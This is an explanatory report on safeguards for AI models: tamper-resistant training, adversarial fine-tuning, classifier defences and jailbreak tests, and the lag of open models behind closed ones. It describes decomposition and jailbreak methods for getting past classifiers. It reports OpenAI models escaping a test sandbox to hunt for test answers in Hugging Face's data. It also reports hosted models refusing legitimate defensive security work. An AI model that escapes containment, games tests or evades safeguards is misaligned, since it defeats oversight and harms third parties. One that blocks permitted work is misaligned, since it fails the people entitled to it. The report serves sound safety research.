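Tamper-resistant training tries to change a finished model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

TAR includes the attack in the training. A program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for several steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage next time, and repeats this with different attacks. If *w* stands for the original weights and *A(w)* for the weights after attack *A*, training tries to lower

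average over attacks of H(*A(w)*) + λ × R(*w*)

where H measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and R measures how far the original model has drifted from its normal behaviour on harmless text. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much they care about preserving that behaviour.

Suppose one set of weights gives H = 0.02 before an attack and 0.80 after it, while another gives 0.03 before and 0.30 after. Ordinary refusal training would favour the first set because it looks slightly safer at release, whereas TAR would favour the second if both preserved ordinary abilities equally well.

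*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a later method, SEAM, which is meant to make tampering ruin the model. SEAM trains the model so that the changes to its weights that make harmful answers more likely are the opposite of the changes that improve ordinary answers. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers then also makes its ordinary answers worse.

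Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried. Later testers had less success reproducing this result. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review wrote in October 2026 about a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands all tampering attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *TamperBench* about defences that rely on refusals.

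The study covered 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, the researchers tried 40 settings of the attack. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal. They then scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

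TAR did better than most. It lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

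Defences helped against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with harmful text making up 2% of the training examples. A defence called Booster, which they had tuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may stop a company from accidentally weakening its model's refusals, or slow down a customer who hides a few harmful examples among harmless ones. None stopped an attacker who could train at full strength. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

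Kuo and colleagues found that models trained with TAR or SEAM can also be attacked without fine-tuning. Their attacks raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. SEAM offered little protection, while TAR made the attacks much less successful but did not stop them. Both methods train mainly against fine-tuning and leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where other techniques can still reach it. Kuo and colleagues' own addition to the training lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

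Neither study tested models trained on filtered data. Their results are therefore evidence against training a model to withhold harmful information it has learned, but provide little evidence on whether filtering can prevent it from learning that information.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Since no developer can promise that a safeguard will hold, a cautious developer can assume it will fail and measure what attackers would gain. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods.

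The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

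On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the estimated score of human experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have missed this ability. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In outside tests that OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

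The altered model did worse in cyber, scoring below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cyber even after this training, and OpenAI then published the weights.

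The study also raised doubts about partial filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. A model will probably still learn a fact that appears 50 times in its training data instead of 100. The *Deep Ignorance* team, by contrast, removed every document its filter flagged. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough of them for outsiders to compare filters.

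Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting the filtered documents back. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They warned that small open models might one day reach the High threshold too. A year later, Anthropic argued that the open-weight GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk.

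The main criticism is that OpenAI set the threshold, chose most of the tests and judged the result, all for a product it wanted to release. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained more broadly in July 2026 that developers measure safety privately against standards they set themselves and are not obliged to publish the results. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release.

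OpenAI reported fine-tuning its open-weight model as an attacker would before releasing it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this. Outsiders with full access to a model could run such tests instead of its developer. The UK AI Security Institute rates these audits, along with data selection, among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

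### What remains unsolved

The March 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, lists 16 open technical problems. One is that other teams seldom reproduce inventors' results. Inventors often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but under other teams' attacks, the best defences added after training last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Inventors usually train against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can use a different one. Training against a wider range might help, or there may be a limit to how thoroughly training can suppress knowledge that a model already has.

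Filtering training data also has unsolved problems. Filters have to cover images as well as text, and developers may only discover a mistake after an expensive training run. Models can also draw conclusions that no single document states. A model might therefore acquire a dangerous ability from documents that each looked harmless, and nobody can yet predict when that will happen.

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering too much trouble. They add that nobody knows whether even this is possible. Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle to tampering. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that a capable AI agent can do much of the engineering for an attacker, which leaves cost as the main barrier.

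Developers could also avoid handing over a complete, usable model. They could publish some of its layers and keep the rest on their own servers. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and researchers don't know how much a developer would have to hold back. Tying a model to special secure hardware would shut out many legitimate users. Developers could instead encrypt the weights they publish, so that the model would accept only inputs they had encrypted. Existing systems that do this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred billion.

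## How well developers' restrictions work and what they cost legitimate users

A developer that keeps its model's weights private doesn't need safeguards that survive tampering, but its safeguards still have to stop people from misusing the model through the requests they send. If a determined user can easily get past them, keeping the model closed protects little. If the safeguards also stop many honest users, they may do more harm than good.

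### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of one such safeguard, a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff build it from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that sets out forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, while the permitted content includes explaining household chemicals, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory procedures. Without the list of permitted content, the classifier would be more likely to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

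A language model not trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or disguise them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. Engineers add many ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune two language models on the combined data.

One of these classifiers checks each request. The other reads the main model's answer as it appears and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. When staff learn of a new danger, they can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without first collecting real conversations about it.

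### The 2025 results

The best-known results come from two versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

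The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (margin of error about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, the most successful tester answered only six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of thousands of computer-generated attacks, of kinds left out of its training, from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was tested against automated attacks, not against people who could adapt to it. The 2025 paper therefore showed that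 one version could withstand thousands of hours of human effort and that another was cheap enough to use, but it did not show that a single version could do both.

The paper also measured the effect of each safeguard. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16%. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the request classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier to 0.5%.

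Partial protection may still prevent a weapon if making one takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose an unrestricted AI system gives someone a 95% chance of completing each step. Behind the classifiers, the person gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one, which gives only a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then

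0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

In a ten-step process, reducing the chance of completing each step from 95% to 77% reduces the chance of completing all ten from 60% to 7%. Sharma and colleagues called this mathematical model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try, but a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing uncovered 13 attacks on this design that each obtained harmful answers to most of a set of target questions. Four of them worked on every question, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The attacks succeeded partly because the answer classifier had no access to the request, so it sometimes lacked the context to recognise a harmful answer.

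Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but needed more computation, so they put a less demanding detector in front of it, at first a small classifier and later an activation monitor. The table shows their results, where a "serious weakness" is an attack that obtained harmful answers to more than five target questions.

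| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Activation monitor, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

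Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, and no attack worked on all eight target questions. Unlike the 2025 prototype, this system both withstood prolonged human testing and kept its refusal rate low enough for a commercial product.

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The gain in security is less certain because it rests on testers finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. If the final design had been as weak as the older one, the expected number would have been about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In their own comparison, though, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design accounts for only a small part of that difference.

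The results also depend on who does the testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that used two classifiers in sequence, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic staff ran the study and decided what counted as a success.

An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. This gives some extra protection, since a novice can't tell which parts of a bad answer are wrong. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the drop in accuracy disappeared as models became more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

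### Uneven protection across companies

One company's strong safeguards do little to prevent misuse if an attacker can use another company's model. In their July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When an experienced tester chose the combinations of techniques, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 of 500 were for Gemini.

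Protection also varied by subject within one company's products. Ten of the experienced tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company can apparently fix most of the weaknesses in one subject without fixing those in others.

The counts of successful jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human ratings of 600 responses. The judge missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbreak counted as successful may not have given useful help with a weapon.

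The leaderboard's tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to work best against well-protected systems. A clean result for Claude or GPT therefore shows only that common techniques failed. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Because the leaderboard scores only responses to harmful requests, a model that refused every chemistry question would do well on it.

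Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with several layers of safeguards in ChatGPT Agent that July. This supports the view that developers can make restrictions work if they invest in them. The results also suggest that keeping a model closed does little by itself, since all four models were closed.

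### Which part of a system refuses

When a protected system refuses a harmful request, either the model refused it or a guardrail, a classifier placed in front of the model, blocked it. Most studies report only the combined total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, which was easy because a blocked request never reaches the model and gets a fixed reply.

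One study tested a publicly available guardrail on two small open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests in each condition. The guardrail's share of the refusals is G/(G + M), where G is the number of requests the guardrail blocked and M is the number the model itself refused.

| What the guardrail received | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
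| The request in a form it could not read | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. It can occur by accident in a study if the software passes the original test question to the guardrail instead of the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues found test software and a widely used benchmark that made this mistake easy, but they found no published result that the mistake had inflated.

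Testing the guardrail on the plain request overstated its benefit, which would matter to anyone buying one. In that test it appeared to lower attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, but under realistic conditions the reduction was 9 to 20 points.

A high overall refusal rate can also hide a guardrail that does nothing. In one comparison, a protected system refused all 100 harmful requests, and its guardrail had blocked 99 of them. Another refused 91, but its guardrail had blocked none because it couldn't read requests in that form. With a model that usually answered such requests, a guardrail that could read them cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two that couldn't left it at about 60%.

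These figures describe public guardrails on small models, not the systems that protect Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic reported separate results for its own safeguards in 2025, and in that test the classifiers provided most of the protection. But many companies add a public guardrail to an open-weight model, and they might not notice that most refusals come from the model itself until someone fine-tunes them away.

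A system can also look safe because it refuses nearly everything. In tests on Google's Gemini models, Zhang and colleagues found that the defence with the lowest attack success rate also refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. The share of attacks a defence stops therefore means little without the share of legitimate requests it refuses.

### Harm in harmless pieces

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question no reasonable filter would block.

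Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker could gain by having a weak model split a question into innocent-looking parts, send them to a stronger model, and combine the answers. For the test, they wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong.

GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, but 50.6% when the questions were split up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 3% to 46%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than making anything. The models are also several generations old. Still, splitting the questions worked about as well as the best jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and far better on GPT-5, the hardest of the seven models to jailbreak.

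The parts of a split question are also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues measured a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A public classifier scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on these parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Judging users worked better than judging single requests. The researchers' system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asked a larger model to look for a pattern among them, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by hiding a few harmful requests among many harmless ones, and they could avoid the system by spreading their requests over several accounts. The system also requires the developer to keep part of every user's history,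 which is a drawback for people who have done nothing wrong.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had split the work into tasks that looked harmless separately and had posed as a security company testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts and warning victims during that time.

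Both sides can cite this case. Claude's safeguards did not stop the campaign before it reached real targets, even though the model was closed. But Anthropic could detect the campaign, cut off the attackers and alert the victims because the requests passed through its service.

Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 offers some evidence that stronger restrictions help. Nearly all the cases it describes involved the company's less powerful models. The only one involving a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt at illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). This pattern could have other explanations, though, because Anthropic at first limited Mythos to selected partners, so fewer people had the chance to misuse it, and the report can't include misuse that the company didn't notice.

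### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Only about 9% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

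More generally, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When harmful requests are this rare, a filter's rate of wrong blocks matters much more than the share of harmful requests it catches. Even if a filter caught all 100, only about 9% of its blocks would be correct. Halving the rate of wrong blocks to 0.05% would raise the share of correct blocks to 16%. A higher threshold could achieve this, though it would also miss more attacks.

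A developer may reasonably accept blocking ten legitimate requests for each harmful one if a missed request could contribute to a biological attack. Banning a user or calling the police over a single block would be much harder to justify, because the user would probably be innocent. This is one reason companies have people review suspicious accounts.

Wrong blocks fall disproportionately on professionals whose work resembles misuse. A filter rarely mistakes a recipe or a holiday plan for an attack, but a virologist may use the same words as a weapon maker. If 10,000 of the million requests come from biologists and security staff at work, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of them, that makes 500 wrong blocks. Wrongly blocking only 0.05% of the remaining requests adds about 495. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but the professionals send 1% of the requests and receive about half the wrong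 blocks.

Those professionals are wrongly blocked far more often than the average suggests. Someone who sends 50 requests a day at the 5% rate has a 92% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that day, if the blocks are independent. For other users the chance is about 2.5%.

Those rates are invented, but tests of real classifiers show the same pattern. The practical classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam and 26% of those in a graduate-level set. Google's monitor for Gemini made far more mistakes on legitimate security questions than on ordinary prompts.

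Sharma and colleagues think that telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry takes considerable expertise. Larger classifiers confused the two less often at the same level of protection, which suggests that the problem will shrink as classifiers improve. Expertise won't solve all of it, because some legitimate requests differ from dangerous ones only in who sent them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

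Hugging Face ran into that difficulty in July 2026. An AI agent broke into part of the company's systems from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It got in through flaws in the software that processes datasets, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face found that the agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets but had not tampered with the public models or datasets that other companies download.

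The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. They decided to have AI agents read the log to find the actions that mattered, identify every stolen credential and separate real damage from decoys.

They first tried leading models through commercial interfaces. The work required sending large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company didn't name the models at first, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Forlini, the report said the models had "refused a large part of that work".

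Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. It says its agents finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face later published the details of the attack and the investigation in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the intruder was using, but noted that no usage policy restricted the intruder's use of it, while safeguards blocked the company's own defensive work. It still wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised keeping a capable model ready to run locally. This is easier for Hugging Face, which has the staff and hardware to run a large model, than for a school or a small hospital.

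On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers.

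Nobody intended the harm in this incident, so it was not misuse in the usual sense. The restrictions on a public model were not fully in place, so the incident can't show whether they would have stopped a criminal. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected that the activity was unsafe. That is plausible, but the company is assessing its own safeguards.

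The case is better evidence about the burden on defenders, because it shows that safeguards can obstruct urgent and plainly legitimate work, even at a well-known company. How much harm this caused is unclear, since Hugging Face had an alternative available and did not say in its disclosure how much time it lost to the refusals. Willison, an independent software developer who blogs about AI, considered it the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

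### What defenders and providers did next

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how two AI tools refused requests when Andrew Ng's team reviewed the security of its own agent, OpenWorker. OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out how someone might attack the program and then refused to go further. Anthropic's tool, running Fable 5, flagged the request and proposed continuing with a less capable model. Ng says several security officers have complained to his team about such refusals.

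Ng wrote that he couldn't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, but a provider can't easily tell whose code it is. OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request. Attackers could also use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, as Ng's team did, and the refusal would then mainly inconvenience people who prefer the hosted model.

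As a compromise between answering and refusing, Anthropic offers a weaker model, which gives honest users some help without giving attackers the strongest abilities. This works well for routine questions but less well for security reviews, where the weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger model will find.

Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers whose models had refused. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI with cooperating. OpenAI also tightened the security of its test environment and expected this to slow its own research.

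## Whether restriction buys time when open models follow within months

Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused its requests, and attackers can do the same. A developer's restrictions limit access to a dangerous ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The value of restrictions depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How far behind open models are

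Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by testing an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did equally well, and counting the time between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute did this for hacking in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

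The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest required at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier.

The testers also put the models into simulated company networks to see how much of a long attack they could carry out alone. One network has about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The institute gives this result less weight because it had only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't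 keep track of a long task. Nobody was defending the networks, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, also found a four-month gap in hacking for GLM-5.2, but judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead found a larger gap in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. On Epoch's general index, open models trail by about four months on average, according to Mozilla.

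*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using another general index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about two months before Kimi's weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap |
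|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
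| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall ability | 6 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to judge models from every period on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. For instance, an old test that nearly every model passes can no longer reveal a gap between open and closed models.

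The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. When a developer shares a model only with defenders, those defenders get a longer lead than such figures suggest.

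It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Using data from METR, an organisation that rates models by how long a task would take a person, Mozilla found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models. But the length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. In Raschka's figures, the gap doesn't shrink steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

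A model's low price can partly make up for its weakness. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if the model sometimes failed by chance, but not with a step it could never complete.

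### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

AISI cautioned that its figures couldn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models had made in April 2026. Anthropic announced one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

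Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. But Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it found while testing the model, and the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release.

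Anthropic published better figures for a separate effort, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how the number of serious flaws fell at each stage.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
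| Fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked because some maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, according to its dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted the next day.

The programme was only weeks old at that point, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But progress was still slow in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings after nearly five months. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 of them (1.6%) as fixed, while its more detailed ledger listed only 202, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information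 about software flaws, but drew these figures from Anthropic's published records.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was also suspicious of the data and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic can reasonably withhold details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers. It has less excuse for omitting how many flaws its partners fixed, because that number wouldn't help an attacker.

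The main obstacle to fixing flaws is a shortage of people. Someone has to check that each flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and test it. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

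The head start therefore seems to have helped companies with security staff much more than it helped volunteers. Giving the volunteers a longer head start would achieve little unless someone also helped them with the repairs.

### Z.ai's answer to Mythos

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after more safety work. It first shared the model with selected partners, much as Anthropic had done. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before.

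Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's restricted model, with 84.5% on the CyberGym test against 83.8%. It did worse at writing exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which tests this skill. American government testers had measured 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, according to NIST, though they may have run the test differently.

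GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier. The company said the new cyber abilities came from further training. If so, a developer doesn't need to build a model from scratch to close much of the gap, and other groups with enough skill and computing power might be able to improve a downloaded model in the same way.

Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders, who it said shouldn't have to depend on a few closed companies. It offered to scan open-source projects and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen requests, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once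 they were public.

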